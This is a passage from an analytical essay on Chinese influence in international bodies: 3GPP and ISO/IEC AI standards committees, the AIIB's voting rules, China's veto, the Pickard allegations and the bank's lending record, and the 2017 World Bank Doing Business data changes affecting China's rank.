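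China also has influence at 3GPP that doesn't depend on votes. It developed its own standard for 3G, partly to avoid paying royalties to foreign companies, and could threaten to do so again. By 2018 its three large operators, all state-owned, had more than a billion 4G subscribers and bought more equipment than anyone else. CircleID's article claims that Nokia and Ericsson "do not dare oppose their largest customers". That is too strong, given that 3GPP chose LDPC for the data channel, but the other members do have a reason to keep China inside a common standard. This is close to what Stone calls structural power. A separate standard would also hurt China, though, by making it harder for Huawei to sell abroad.

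The United States made the most visible government intervention at 3GPP. In 2019 it put Huawei on a trade blacklist that restricted the exchange of technical information with the company. For a short time, 3GPP chairs had to make a statement about complying with American export rules. The IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standards, also announced restrictions. Both organizations reversed or withdrew their statements after members objected.

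### AI standards in ISO and the IEC

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, which ISO and the IEC set up jointly in 2017. The American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit, runs the committee's secretariat. Members are national standards bodies with one vote each, so Huawei can't gain votes by registering subsidiaries. China's member is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China.

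A united Chinese vote is normal in this system. Chinese companies and institutes discuss a draft in a national "mirror" committee, which settles China's position, and American and European experts do the same at home. Zhu's study for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs describes Chinese work on AI standards as led by companies and guided by the state. The government starts the work, then supports it, and supervises it in the later stages. Companies may therefore have written most of a position that the government agency presents.

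A more serious worry is that China could organize the votes of other countries. European practitioners interviewed for the Clingendael study said that countries do align their votes, although the rules forbid it, and according to the study China can sometimes persuade others to vote with it. China had also signed 90 agreements on standards with 52 countries and regions by September 2019, by Clingendael's count. Fuchs, in *Cooperation and contestation*, counts 44 with 36 states by the end of 2021, presumably using a narrower definition. Chinese experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that many such agreements have "no substance", so the number signed is a poor guide to how many votes China can count on.

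von Ingersleben‐Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards. Governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. She explains the difference partly by who the members of each organization are. Engineers from rival countries can agree on how to describe or test a system because their employers all benefit from a common method. Governments find it harder to agree on what a system should be allowed to do.

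The two kinds of standard overlap, however. Even a technical method for testing a facial recognition system requires someone to decide which errors count and how many are acceptable. SC 42's standards are voluntary, but the EU and China sometimes write technical standards into their regulations. The more often they do this with AI standards, the more reason governments will have to intervene in work they have so far left largely to engineers.

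## The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank: the voting rules

President Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013. It opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, and it lends mainly for infrastructure in Asia. A member's votes depend mainly on how much capital it has subscribed, and China has subscribed by far the most. China has slightly more than a quarter of the votes, so it can block the most important decisions, which need three-quarters. The founding treaty lets China keep this veto for as long as it wants, although the bank's first president suggested otherwise in 2016.

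### How the votes add up

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015), the British government's copy of the treaty, sets out three kinds of votes. A member has one share vote for every share it holds. Each founding member gets another 600 votes. All members also get an equal number of basic votes, which together make up 12 percent of all votes in the bank. A share costs $100,000, but a member pays only a fifth of that and promises to pay the rest if the bank needs it.

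The treaty allotted 981,514 shares to the 57 founders, including 297,804, or 30.34 percent, to China. Adding the founders' 34,200 extra votes to the share votes gives 1,015,714. Basic votes must be 12 percent of the final total, so this sum is the other 88 percent, and the total is about 1,154,220. That leaves about 138,506 basic votes, or 2,430 for each member. Basic votes make up a larger part of the vote for members with few shares, and the Maldives had the fewest.

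| | China | Maldives | All 57 founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share votes | 297,804 | 72 | 981,514 |
| Founder votes | 600 | 600 | 34,200 |
| Basic votes | 2,430 | 2,430 | 138,506 |
| Total votes | 300,834 | 3,102 | 1,154,220 |
| Percentage of shares | 30.34 | 0.007 | 100 |
| Percentage of votes | 26.06 | 0.27 | 100 |

Higashikokubaru (2015) also calculated China's vote share as 26.06 percent in *Doing the Math on AIIB Governance*, a post for the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. India came next with 7.5 percent, then Russia with 5.9 and Germany with 4.1.

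The basic and founder votes reduce China's voting share by about four percentage points. They give the Maldives roughly 37 times the voting power it would have from its capital alone, but that is still only about a quarter of one percent of the total. *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (Lichtenstein 2018) compares these rules with those of older development banks. Lichtenstein was the AIIB's first general counsel, so she knows the treaty well but is not a neutral judge of it. Basic votes make up about 5.5 percent of the total at the World Bank and 20 percent at the Asian Development Bank, so the AIIB's share falls between the two.

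### What China can block and what it can't pass

Each member appoints one governor, and the governors make the largest decisions. For these the treaty requires a supermajority of two-thirds of all governors, who must also hold at least three-quarters of all the votes. The decisions that need it include:

- increasing the bank's capital, or one member's holding of shares
- electing, suspending or removing the president
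- changing the size or make-up of the board of directors
- raising the limit on the bank's total lending
- suspending a member
- amending the treaty or closing the bank.

The 12-member board of directors, which oversees ordinary business, also needs three-quarters of the votes to adopt major policies or to delegate its authority to the president. In both bodies, the threshold is a share of all the votes in the bank, not just those cast. China can therefore block a proposal by abstaining, which is less embarrassing than voting against it.

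China needs the support of many other members to install a president of the bank. But once a president it likes is in office, the other members can't remove him without China's consent.

Most other decisions, including ordinary loans, need only a majority of the votes cast. Admitting a new member needs a majority of the governors and of all the votes. China can't pass or block either kind of decision alone. On the 2015 figures, to be sure of a majority it needed at least the five members with the next most votes (India, Russia, Germany, South Korea and Australia), which brought the total to 50.6 percent. For a supermajority, China would need another 49 percent of the votes and the support of at least 37 other founders.

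Other members can also block a supermajority, but only by working together. Those five countries had 24.5 percent of the votes between them, slightly too little to block one without help, as China can. Small members can block one more easily under the rule on the number of governors. Any 20 of the 57 founders could do it, even the 20 with the fewest shares, which together had only 7 percent of the votes.

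The Stimson Center (2015), another Washington think tank, argues that China's veto may be less threatening than it appears, because China has other ways to influence decisions and using the veto would damage the bank's reputation. That seems right, but a veto can also work without being used, in which case the minutes won't record it. The AIIB's board, like the IMF's, rarely takes formal votes. According to Lichtenstein, its chair judges the sense of the meeting, taking into account how many votes each director represents. Members have little reason to make a proposal if they know China would refuse it.

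### The founding bargain

China originally planned to provide half the bank's capital, according to the Stimson Center, when it and about 20 other Asian countries signed a memorandum on the bank in October 2014. Under the voting formula that the members later adopted, that share would have given China about 43 percent of the votes, enough to block major decisions and close to enough to control ordinary ones.

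China scaled back its share of the bank's capital as more countries joined. On 6 March 2015 its finance minister still said that the bank was not considering applications from outside Asia. Britain applied six days later, and France, Germany and Italy soon followed. The United States had urged its allies to stay out, and American officials complained privately about Britain's "constant accommodation" of China. Australia and South Korea, which had held back out of regard for the United States, applied after the Europeans did. China agreed to set aside a quarter of the capital for countries outside the region, and its own share fell to about 30 percent.

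The Stimson Center treats this as evidence that other countries changed China's behaviour. Callaghan and Hubbard (2016), in *The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, agree that China met the newcomers' concerns but point out that it gave up little control in doing so. They suspect that some governments cared less about the bank's rules than their public statements implied.

Both accounts fit the numbers, but the second explains more about the veto. China gave up a lot of voting power between its first plan and the treaty, but kept just enough to retain its veto. If it had let other members take about 12,300 of its shares, or 4 percent of its allotment, it would have fallen below 25 percent of the votes and lost the veto. China could have answered its critics with that small concession.

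China might have ended up with a veto without seeking one, simply by accepting the standard rules. The negotiators based each country's allotment of shares on the size of its economy, and three-quarters is the usual threshold for major decisions at development banks. But China could still have taken fewer shares, and it reportedly offered to.

Callaghan and Hubbard cite a 2015 press report that China had offered to give up its veto if European countries joined. They did join, and China kept the veto. Caixin Global's *China Said to Likely Enjoy Veto Power over AIIB's Big Decisions* (2015) instead cited a source close to the bank, who said that China was not seeking a veto and would go below a quarter of the votes if countries such as Japan and the United States wanted to join. This version fits what happened better, since neither country became a founder, but it rests on one unnamed source,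 who spoke when China was already likely to have a veto.

The absence of the United States and Japan mattered more than any offer. If both had joined as founders and taken 42,100 shares between them, about half as many as India, and all other allotments had stayed the same, China would have fallen below 25 percent of the vote without giving up any shares. Two economies of that size would have been entitled to far more.

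The United States and Japan both said they were worried about how China would run the bank. Callaghan and Hubbard think the United States could have limited Chinese influence better from inside, but they attribute its absence to Congress. Congress had refused to pass a reform that would have given China a larger say in the IMF, and it was not going to pay for membership of a new bank led by China. Japan wanted to protect its leading position at the ADB. By staying out over their worries about governance, the two countries left China with a veto it probably would not have had if they had joined.

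### Why new members don't remove the veto

The founders chose Jin Liqun, a former Chinese vice minister of finance, as the bank's first president. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2016, he said that China did not intend to use its veto, which would in any case be "lost gradually" as the many countries waiting to join reduced China's share of the votes. He also promised that the bank would not raise the voting threshold to preserve the veto. Beijing Review, a Chinese state media outlet, reported his remarks in *AIIB Chief Rules Out China Veto Power* (2016).

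China has kept its veto as the bank has grown. By the eighth annual meeting, in 2023, the bank was about to have 109 members, almost twice as many as at the start. International Intrigue's *China’s development bank just got a tad bigger*, an article about that meeting, put China's voting share at 26.6 percent, higher than the 26.06 percent calculated from the treaty. A newsletter is not the best source, and Beijing Review had printed the same 26.6 percent in 2016, possibly by mistake. But the figure is believable, because some founders were slow to take up their shares. In a 2018 filing in the United States, AIIB still listed Brazil, South Africa and Kuwait as prospective members. The treaty had allotted them 43,075 shares together. Without those three, and before anyone else joined, China's voting share would have been about 27.3 percent.

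New members do little to dilute China's voting power because most of them buy few shares. Each also gets an equal part of the basic votes, but China holds very few of those. If 52 countries had joined the original 57 with basic votes alone, China's share of all votes would have fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Larger purchases would make more difference, but the treaty limits the bank to one million shares and left only 18,486 unallocated. If 109 members held all the shares, China would still have 25.5 percent of the votes, and adding more members could not reduce that below 25.4 percent. The limit seems to have stayed in place, since AIIB (2026) gave the bank's capital as $100 billion in January 2026. So unless China has given up some of its shares, it must still have had its veto then.

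In a bank of 109 members, China's share of the vote would fall below 25 percent only if the other members held about 39,300 more shares than the treaty allotted to them in 2015. That is roughly 20,800 more than are available, so the bank would have to raise its capital by at least $2.1 billion, and China would have to buy none of the new shares.

China can prevent its share from being diluted in two ways. A capital increase needs a supermajority, so China can block it. If China wants the bank to grow, it can use its treaty right to buy enough of the new shares to keep its existing proportion. The other members can't remove that right without China, because changing it requires every governor's agreement. India or any other member would also need a supermajority, and therefore China's consent, to buy a larger holding on its own.

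These rules also protect other members, because China can't increase its own share without their approval and they have the same right to take part in a capital increase. But the rules also keep voting shares from changing much unless China wants them to. Jin may have expected that the bank would one day raise more capital and that China would choose not to take its full part, but he was wrong if he meant that new members alone would end the veto.

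Jin's promise about the threshold has held so far, but it hasn't been tested. China hasn't needed a higher threshold, and it couldn't impose one alone because that would require an amendment. Jin also wasn't really in a position to make the promise, since the president has no vote among the governors. The promise would matter if the other members badly wanted a capital increase that reduced China's share. China could then demand a higher threshold in return for its consent, which is roughly what the United States did at the World Bank.

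### The American veto

Jin mentioned that case himself. In 1947 the United States had 35 percent of the World Bank's votes, and an amendment to the bank's charter needed 80 percent, so the American share could fall a long way before the country lost its veto. By the late 1980s that share was about to drop below 20 percent. In 1989 the members raised the threshold to 85 percent, the same as the IMF's for quota changes. Jin attributed the fall in the American share to new members joining. Lichtenstein links the amendment to an agreement under which the American share would fall and Japan would become the second-largest shareholder. Either way, Jin was right on his main point, that the United States kept its veto because the members changed the rule.

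| Institution | Largest member | Its share of votes | Threshold | Can it block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIIB | China | 26.06% (2015) | 75% for major decisions | Yes |
| World Bank | United States | 15.02% (about 2015) | 85% for charter amendments | Yes, barely |
| IMF | United States | 17% (2008) | 85% for quota changes | Yes |
| ADB | Japan | 12.84% (about 2015) | 75% for most major decisions | No |

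China's veto is more secure than the American one at the World Bank, which the United States would have lost if its share of the votes had fallen by a few hundredths of a percentage point. China's veto also covers more decisions. Amending the World Bank's charter takes 85 percent of the votes, but adding directors takes only 80 percent, so the United States can't block that alone. The directors choose the World Bank's president by simple majority, so the United States has no formal veto to back up the custom of appointing an American. *AIIB Voting Power* (Higashikokubaru, 2015) notes that China has a slightly larger share of the votes at the AIIB than the United States and Japan have together at the ADB.

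The comparison is a little unfair to China, however, because the AIIB is new, while the other institutions have had decades to dilute their founders' shares. When the World Bank was equally new, the United States had a considerably larger share of it than China had of the AIIB.

China accepted fewer votes than it had planned, and fewer than its capital alone would have given it. Its limited power to pass decisions fits Stone's prediction of formal restraint fairly well. But its power to block decisions fits the prediction badly, because China kept a formal veto over matters, such as the choice of president, that the United States and Japan have managed through custom.

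Callaghan and Hubbard suggest that China may not yet have understood how much a large shareholder can achieve informally. That may be so, but China also had less reason than the United States to rely on custom. The United States could expect its allies to go on accepting an American president of the World Bank, as they had since the 1940s. China was starting a bank with India, a rival, and with European governments that had joined against American advice and might change their minds. A rule in the treaty would protect China's interests even if relations with the other members got worse.

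## The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank: control in practice

China can block the AIIB's biggest decisions on its own, but it needs other members' votes to approve an ordinary loan. Vote counts are a poor guide to its influence over loans, though, because the board of directors has never turned one down. Staff in Beijing, who work under a Chinese president, do most of the selection before loans reach the board. In 2023 a Canadian executive resigned and claimed that Communist Party members controlled the bank from within. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and the main studies of the bank's lending have not found that it favours countries friendly to China.

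### How a loan reaches the board

Both of the bank's presidents have had close ties to China's finance ministry. Jin Liqun, the first, had also been a vice president of the Asian Development Bank. His second term was due to end in January 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Canada's Withdrawal Process from the 'Asia Infrastructure Investment Bank'*, and Zou Jiayi succeeded him that year. Adams and Solomon (2026) object to her ties to the Chinese Communist Party and to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body, in *Canada walked away from the AIIB once*, written for The Epoch Times, a newspaper fiercely opposed to the party. But a finance official from the largest shareholder is not a surprising choice, just as Americans run the World Bank by custom.

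The president appoints the staff, recommends vice presidents to the board and strongly influences which loans the directors see. The bank's report on its own governance (AIIB 2023) describes the procedure. A committee of five senior officials screens each proposal. If they disagree, or if the proposal is complex, it goes to the bank's top managers and then to the president for a decision. Staff study the projects that pass, and a second committee reviews them twice. The president then recommends a project to the board or, for some projects, approves it himself under powers the board has delegated. Every three months, the directors receive a list of the projects in preparation, for information.

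The 12 directors don't live in Beijing, whereas those of the IMF and the World Bank work full time at headquarters. A director who flies in for meetings has few chances to talk to a project team informally, while Chinese officials are in the same city as the staff all year. Stone found that the American director at the IMF gained a lot from informal access to staff, so China is well placed to do the same.

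*Not Two Worlds* (Huikuri and Shim 2026), a working paper on the bank's lending, reports that every board approval so far has been unanimous. It concludes that political intervention is most likely in the early stages, before a project reaches the board. Projects can also be dropped at that stage for innocent reasons. The AIIB was preparing to lend $200 million for Amaravati, a planned state capital in India, alongside $300 million from the World Bank. It pulled out after India withdrew its request to the World Bank, so the AIIB's directors never voted on the loan.

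The other members have some ways to check the president. The board can choose to decide on any project that he would otherwise approve, and it discussed the delegation rules five times before changing them in December 2022. Everyone on the senior management team has a different nationality. About half of the bank's financing goes to projects it funds jointly with other development banks, whose staff would probably notice if the AIIB tried to shape a project to suit Beijing.

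### Bob Pickard's resignation

Bob Pickard had worked in public relations for more than 30 years when he became the AIIB's communications chief in March 2022. He reported directly to Jin. He resigned on 12 June 2023, and two days later he left China and made his allegations public. Razdan's *Canada halts ‘government-led activity’ at AIIB amid claims of Chinese Communist Party* quotes him as saying, "Party people run the bank". He also said that party members operated "like an invisible government inside the bank".

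Pickard later gave Canadian members of parliament more detail, according to the Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet. He said about 40 percent of the staff were Chinese nationals, many of them with party ties, and that his assistant had secretly reported to senior party officials on his contacts with journalists and civil society groups. He also described discussions, which he said he had been told to keep confidential, about letting Russian firms bid for the bank's contracts despite sanctions.

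The claim about the assistant is the most serious. Bank employees promise in writing not to take instructions from any government or outside authority, and secretly reporting to the party would be hard to reconcile with that promise. But even if the claim is true, it shows that the party watched a foreign executive, not that it chose the bank's loans. The number of party members on the staff is weaker evidence than Pickard suggests. The party has about 100 million members, and senior Chinese officials and state bankers usually belong to it, so a bank that hires experienced people in Beijing will employ many party members.

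Pickard had no documents to support his account, so outsiders have only his word for it. When members of parliament pressed him for evidence, he replied that he was an eyewitness and that taking papers out of the bank would have exposed him to severe consequences, which is a reasonable fear for someone working in Beijing.

### What the bank's own review could establish

The Chinese embassy in Canada called the allegations "outright lies". On 15 June the AIIB's board agreed to an internal review, which the bank published on 7 July. The bank's general counsel led the review with a team of ten staff, and a group of directors oversaw it. In 12 days the team read emails, text messages and official records, and interviewed more than 30 people, including Jin, the other senior managers and the whole communications team.

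They found no evidence of improper influence on the bank's decisions, and no interviewee reported any. They concluded that Pickard's allegations were "incorrect and unsubstantiated", and described him as a poor manager who missed important meetings and left more than half of his department's budget unspent. Pickard told Marszalek (2023), a reporter for the public relations news site PRovoke Media, that the conflicts "were between me and the Communist Party members whose excessive influence I challenged".

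The team found only one record of him mentioning party membership while at the bank. In May 2023, he messaged an official in the president's office that a subordinate who had complained about him was "incompetent but … a party member". He withdrew the remark the following Monday. He was complaining about an employee, not warning about the bank, though an executive who believed the party was watching him might not have put a warning in writing.

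The word "incorrect" is stronger than the team's evidence supports. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that 12 days was too short to ask all the staff for information, and that without Pickard's help it was "unable to verify the veracity of his allegations". He was partly to blame for that. The bank says it invited him to take part on 17 June, and that he declined an interview in his reply on 1 July and never sent the written statement he promised.

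The interviews are also weak evidence, because employees were answering their own employer's questions about a very sensitive subject. The bank's staff survey the year before had shown a need to encourage people to speak up. The team also cited favourable statements from the bank's International Advisory Panel, whose members the president selects.

The review had little outside supervision. Chris Legg, a former Australian treasury official who had been Australia's chief negotiator when the bank was founded, gave unpaid advice on the review's design and conduct. Legg (2023) wrote afterwards that he had neither seen the material collected nor influenced the findings. Danny Alexander, an AIIB vice president, nevertheless said the review had "exhausted" the allegations, according to The News International's *AIIB internal review throws out CCP's control allegations*.

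There is little independent evidence on either side. Ifri, a French foreign policy institute, has found no evidence so far that the party interferes in the bank's governance, but warns that power in the bank is concentrated enough for China to turn it into a geopolitical tool. Huikuri and Shim looked up the careers of the staff who lead the bank's projects. About 21 percent of the projects had at least one Indian leader, and 15 percent had at least one Chinese leader. Most of the leaders had worked for Western-led international organizations. It would be difficult for the party to secretly direct such a group, but these staff only carry out projects, while senior officials decide which proposals to take up.

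### Canada's unfinished review

On the day Pickard went public, Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's finance minister and deputy prime minister, halted all government-led activity at the bank and ordered a review of the allegations and of Canada's membership (Government of Canada, *Remarks for the Deputy Prime Minister regarding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, 2023). Canadian officials had worried about the bank before. A 2019 foreign ministry briefing book described it and the Belt and Road as ways for China to extend its economic influence and its model of governance.

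That October Canadian officials consulted their counterparts from Australia, Germany, Sweden and Britain. In December Ottawa announced that its participation would remain "indefinitely suspended" and that it would follow events through partners who were still active shareholders (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada consulting with international partners to further review the Asian Infrastructure Investment*, 2023). Gu (2023) says in *Three lessons the AIIB learned after Pickard’s storm in a teacup* that Canada asked its allies for support in vain. Gu teaches at a state university in Beijing and clearly takes the bank's side, but none of the four governments had followed Canada's example by then.

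Canada suspended its participation but still holds its shares, which cost about US$159 million. When it joined in 2018, it committed nearly US$1 billion, most of which it would have to pay only if the bank called for it. The finance department has refused to release its findings, and it blacked out key parts of a 2025 memo to the finance minister before disclosing it.

The review was still open more than three years after it began, according to China Money Network's *Canada Stalls on Rejoining China-Led Bank Amid Diplomatic Tensions* (2026), which summarizes a Globe and Mail report. By then Prime Minister Mark Carney was trying to repair relations with Beijing. A former Canadian official suggested that China could see Canada's return to the bank as a win, so any return should be part of a reciprocal deal. Carney met President Xi in Shenzhen on 17 November 2026, and they discussed trade and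 closer cooperation on financial services, but The Business Times' *China-Canada relations more stable, Carney says as he meets Xi* (2026) reports no decision on the AIIB.

The suspension shows that Ottawa took Pickard seriously in June 2023. Critics of the bank often cite it as support for his account, but the government has published no findings and so has not confirmed what he said. Whether Canada returns now seems to depend more on trade and relations with Beijing than on his claims.

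### Whether the loans favour China's friends

Loans are better documented publicly than conversations between officials. If China used the AIIB as the United States has used the IMF, countries close to Beijing should get more projects than comparable countries without close ties.

Kaya, Kilby and Kay (2021), in *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as an instrument for Chinese influence*, studied the bank's early lending and found that countries with weak economic ties to China had better access to loans. They call this "remedial multilateralism", meaning that China uses a multilateral bank to make up for ties it lacks. On this view, the bank serves China by attracting new partners rather than rewarding old ones.

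Huikuri and Shim repeated the exercise with more data. Their main sample covers 62 member countries, without China or any high-income country. They tested whether a country's trade with China, agreement with China in UN votes or membership of the Belt and Road was related to whether it received an AIIB project in a given year, allowing for its size, wealth, growth and level of democracy. They found neither favouritism nor the remedial pattern, because none of the three ties to China made a clear difference in the main results. However, the estimates are fairly imprecise and the one for Belt and Road members is positive, so they could have missed a moderate preference for those countries.

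Earlier borrowing from the World Bank did predict AIIB projects. Huikuri and Shim argue that China is trying to win over the World Bank's clients. They tried to rule out other explanations by looking at how the World Bank's lending shifts with its cash position. When it is short of cash, it tends to favour its regular borrowers, for reasons unrelated to China. Using only these shifts, they estimate that a country was 11 percent more likely to get an AIIB project when its World Bank financing nearly tripled (a rise of one unit on a logarithmic scale).

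But joint lending explains most of Huikuri and Shim's results more simply, and they did not analyse joint projects separately. By mid-2023 the AIIB had approved 221 projects and had financed 60 projects jointly with the World Bank. If the World Bank lends more to a country and the AIIB joins some of those projects, lending by both banks will rise even if China isn't trying to win the country over.

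| Huikuri and Shim's finding | Could joint projects explain it? |
|---|---|
| World Bank clients are more likely to get AIIB projects | Yes |
| The link holds for AIIB loans to governments but not to companies | Yes, since World Bank loans go to governments |
| World Bank loans for purposes other than infrastructure also predict AIIB projects | Partly, since countries that borrow for one purpose often borrow for others |
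| The AIIB sends staff with experience of Western-led organizations to World Bank clients | Yes, since they are the obvious people to run joint projects |
| Countries with an elected seat on the World Bank's board are more likely to get AIIB projects | Not easily |

The result for board seats is therefore the most interesting. Huikuri and Shim estimate that a country with an otherwise even chance of an AIIB project in a given year had about a 75 percent chance if it held a seat on the World Bank's board, even after allowing for its World Bank loans. Twenty of the World Bank's directors come from middle- and low-income countries and serve two-year terms. Many groups of countries fill their seat by rotation, so a country often gains one for reasons unrelated to its need for money, much as in the studies of temporary members of the UN Security Council.

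The study shows which countries received loans, but not who chose them or why. China may well want friends on the World Bank's board. Managers of a young bank also want influential partners, however, and they might court the same countries even if no one in Beijing asked them to.

There is also evidence of political lending by the World Bank. A 2023 study by Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, as summarized by Huikuri and Shim, found that the World Bank temporarily lent less to the AIIB's founding members after the AIIB opened. Huikuri and Shim describe this as punishment for joining a rival. If that is right, AIIB members risked losing money from the bank where the United States has most influence. There is no comparable finding that the AIIB punished countries for being close to Washington.

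### India, Russia and the contracts

India is the AIIB's largest borrower, both by number of projects and by amount. Because India is China's rival, its borrowing is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the bank rewards China's friends. India's size, great need for infrastructure and position as the bank's second-largest shareholder can explain its loans without politics. In November 2022 the board limited how much of the bank's lending could go to its largest borrower and to its three largest together. Any bank would worry about relying so heavily on one customer, so the rule need not have been aimed at India.

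China has also borrowed from the AIIB. Huikuri and Shim leave these loans out of their statistics because China can't be a close or distant partner of itself. But the loans directly benefit the bank's leading state, and China can take them quite openly, because the treaty allows any member to borrow.

Russia is the best example of the bank acting against a partner of China. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AIIB's management put all business with Russia and Belarus on hold and under review. Russia is one of the bank's largest shareholders, and China did not join the Western sanctions.

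Huikuri and Shim conclude that the bank put its reputation ahead of political alignment with Moscow. It had a strong financial reason to do so, because it raises money by selling bonds around the world, and its top credit ratings keep that borrowing cheap. New loans to Russia could have put both the bond sales and the ratings at risk. China, the bank's largest shareholder, had good reason to avoid that, and it could still help Russia directly. So the hold shows that the bank would not take large risks for China's partner, but not that it defied China. Pickard's claim about contracts for Russian firms, if true, would mean that some people in the bank wanted to make exceptions.

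A leading state might also profit from contracts. In AIIB projects the borrower, not the bank, chooses the suppliers, and the bank's rules set no preference by country. According to the bank, most contracts go to firms in the borrowing countries, though firms from elsewhere win a significant number. China also borrows from the bank, so a total for Chinese firms would include projects in China, where they would be expected to win most contracts. A fair test would compare how often Chinese firms win contracts in other countries with how often they do so in similar World Bank projects. Canadian firms have won very few contracts, according to Adams and Solomon, although Canadian ministers had promised thousands of jobs.

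### Little need to interfere, or a reputation to build

Wilson, in *What does China want from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank*, found little evidence that AIIB loans were advancing Chinese strategic agendas. One explanation for this apparent restraint is that China has little need to interfere in the AIIB because it already has better tools. Its government owns two large policy banks, the China Development Bank and the Export-Import Bank of China, which can finance a friendly government or a Belt and Road project without asking other AIIB members such as India or Germany.

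This explanation works less well for countries where loans from Chinese state banks are unwelcome. In a master's thesis on India and the Philippines, Milto argues that the AIIB becomes especially active when other channels for Chinese money are blocked. If so, China might value the bank highly in those countries. But it wouldn't need to override anyone, since the borrowers want the loans and the other members are happy to approve them.

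The other explanation is that China has held back to build a good reputation. Kirk describes the AIIB as "designed to please" and sees it as an effective instrument of Chinese soft power. In its first years the bank had to win over European governments, rating agencies and the World Bank, and obvious favouritism would have put them off. If so, China's restraint could weaken once the bank is well established. In 2025 the AIIB announced a plan to double its annual financing to $17 billion by 2030, which would make it more useful to China and harder for borrowers to do without.

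China's restraint so far fits both explanations, and both may be partly right. But they lead to different predictions when China's own banks can't help it. Suppose India asked the AIIB to finance a road in Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims. A loan from the China Development Bank would do nothing to stop the road. If China has held back only because it rarely needs to interfere, it would try to stop this project, whereas if it is protecting the AIIB's reputation, it might let the loan go ahead or look for a quiet way to prevent it. Quiet interference would be easy to miss because the AIIB doesn't publish a project summary until after the initial screening. If staff dropped the road before then, the public record would look the same as if India had never asked.

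## The World Bank's Doing Business ranking: pressure without votes

In October 2017 World Bank staff altered the data on China in *Doing Business*, the Bank's annual ranking of how easy each country makes it to run a company. The change moved China from 85th to 78th in the published edition. China held less than 5 percent of the shares in the Bank's main lending arm, far too few to block a major decision alone, and members didn't vote on the ranking. But Chinese officials had complained about their country's rank for months while the Bank's managers were trying to raise new capital from its members. An outside investigation later reconstructed the events almost day by day, which makes this probably the best documented case of informal Chinese influence in an organization that China doesn't lead.

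### Why governments cared about their rank

The index covered business regulation in 190 economies. The Bank asked experts in each country how a hypothetical firm that followed every rule would fare, such as how long it would take to get a construction permit or clear customs. The Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal That Could Topple the Heads of the World*, whose author sat on a panel that reviewed the index, explains that staff debated and adjusted the answers, with input from governments, rather than simply averaging them. The scores therefore depended partly on judgment, and outsiders could not easily check them.

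Governments wanted a high rank because it might attract investors. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda set up a unit to raise his country's score, and Narendra Modi campaigned for re-election on India's rising position. The index also informed 676 of the Bank's own projects, with $15.5 billion in loans, between 2010 and 2020, according to an internal review cited in Bloomberg's *World Bank’s Malpass Weighed Changes That Threatened China Rank*.

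### From complaint to changed data

After staff reported irregularities in 2020, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how they happened. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the firm's report, is based on a review of 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

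In 2017 the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, were asking members for more capital. Georgieva told the lawyers that the Bank would be in "very deep trouble" if the campaign missed its goals. China worried about how the Bank would recalculate each member's shares.

From May 2017, senior Chinese officials told Kim and others that China's rank in the previous edition, 78th, did not reflect its reforms. Kim replied that the method might need updating but that China should concentrate on further reforms, which he said was his answer to every country that complained. The contacts became more frequent in the weeks before the next edition was published. In September, China's executive director on the Bank's board told staff that "everyone" would be relieved if the rank improved. Over dinner on 14 October, another senior official told Georgieva that she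 was "the responsible person" to "ensure" that the new edition acknowledged China's reforms.

By then Kim's office knew that China was about to fall seven places. China's score had improved, but countries ranked near it had improved more. The team sent the edition to the printer on 16 October with China in 85th place. The next day Kim's aides met the index's managers and asked how China might do better, and over the following days staff considered several ways to change the result.

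| Option | China's rank | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the draft | 85 | The senior director overseeing the index recommended this on 19 October |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Georgieva rejected it |
| Add Macao's data as well | Not calculated | The team had no data on Macao |
| Use the better result of Beijing and Shanghai, not an average | Higher, but other countries would also rise | The senior director called it unworkable |
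| Change three data points for China | 78 | Staff did this |

Georgieva took charge on 18 October. According to Machen and colleagues, she told the managers that they could not use Hong Kong's data, for political reasons, and needed another solution. She also criticized the Bank's China country director for mismanaging the relationship. He then asked China's executive director how Beijing would react to a lower rank, and learned that it would not be pleased.

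The final changes involved Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index and by then an adviser to Georgieva. A few managers looked for data points that experts could reasonably dispute and that could be changed without affecting other countries. One was a Chinese law on secured lending, for which the team had earlier refused full credit. The managers gave China more credit for this law and changed the country's results for starting a business and paying taxes. When they sent the changes to Djankov, he replied, "Excellent work. Please go ahead with report publication."

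The changes raised China's score only slightly, from 64.5 to 65.3, according to the Bank's later review, quoted in Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business*. That difference put China seven places higher, at 78th. Seven other countries presumably dropped one place each, too small a loss for any of them to notice. China had also ranked 78th the year before, so it did not climb in the ranking, although accounts of the affair sometimes suggest it did.

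### What China asked for

Machen and colleagues describe no Chinese request for a specific change. The officials wanted a better rank and recognition of their reforms, and Bank staff worked out how to provide both. Machen and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not mean to imply that Chinese officials acted inappropriately, since governments often took a legitimate interest in their rankings. But they list only Bank employees among their interviewees, so the Chinese side of these conversations is largely missing. The Bank also wiped phones when employees left or upgraded them, which may have destroyed relevant messages.

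The evidence that the changes were improper is strong and doesn't depend on WilmerHale's investigation. The Bank's economics department had concluded in December 2020 that neither the index's method nor new information justified the changes, and internal auditors confirmed this. The auditors interviewed 15 members of the team about the 2018 and 2020 editions. Nine said they had felt direct or indirect pressure to manipulate data, and eight of the nine had complied.

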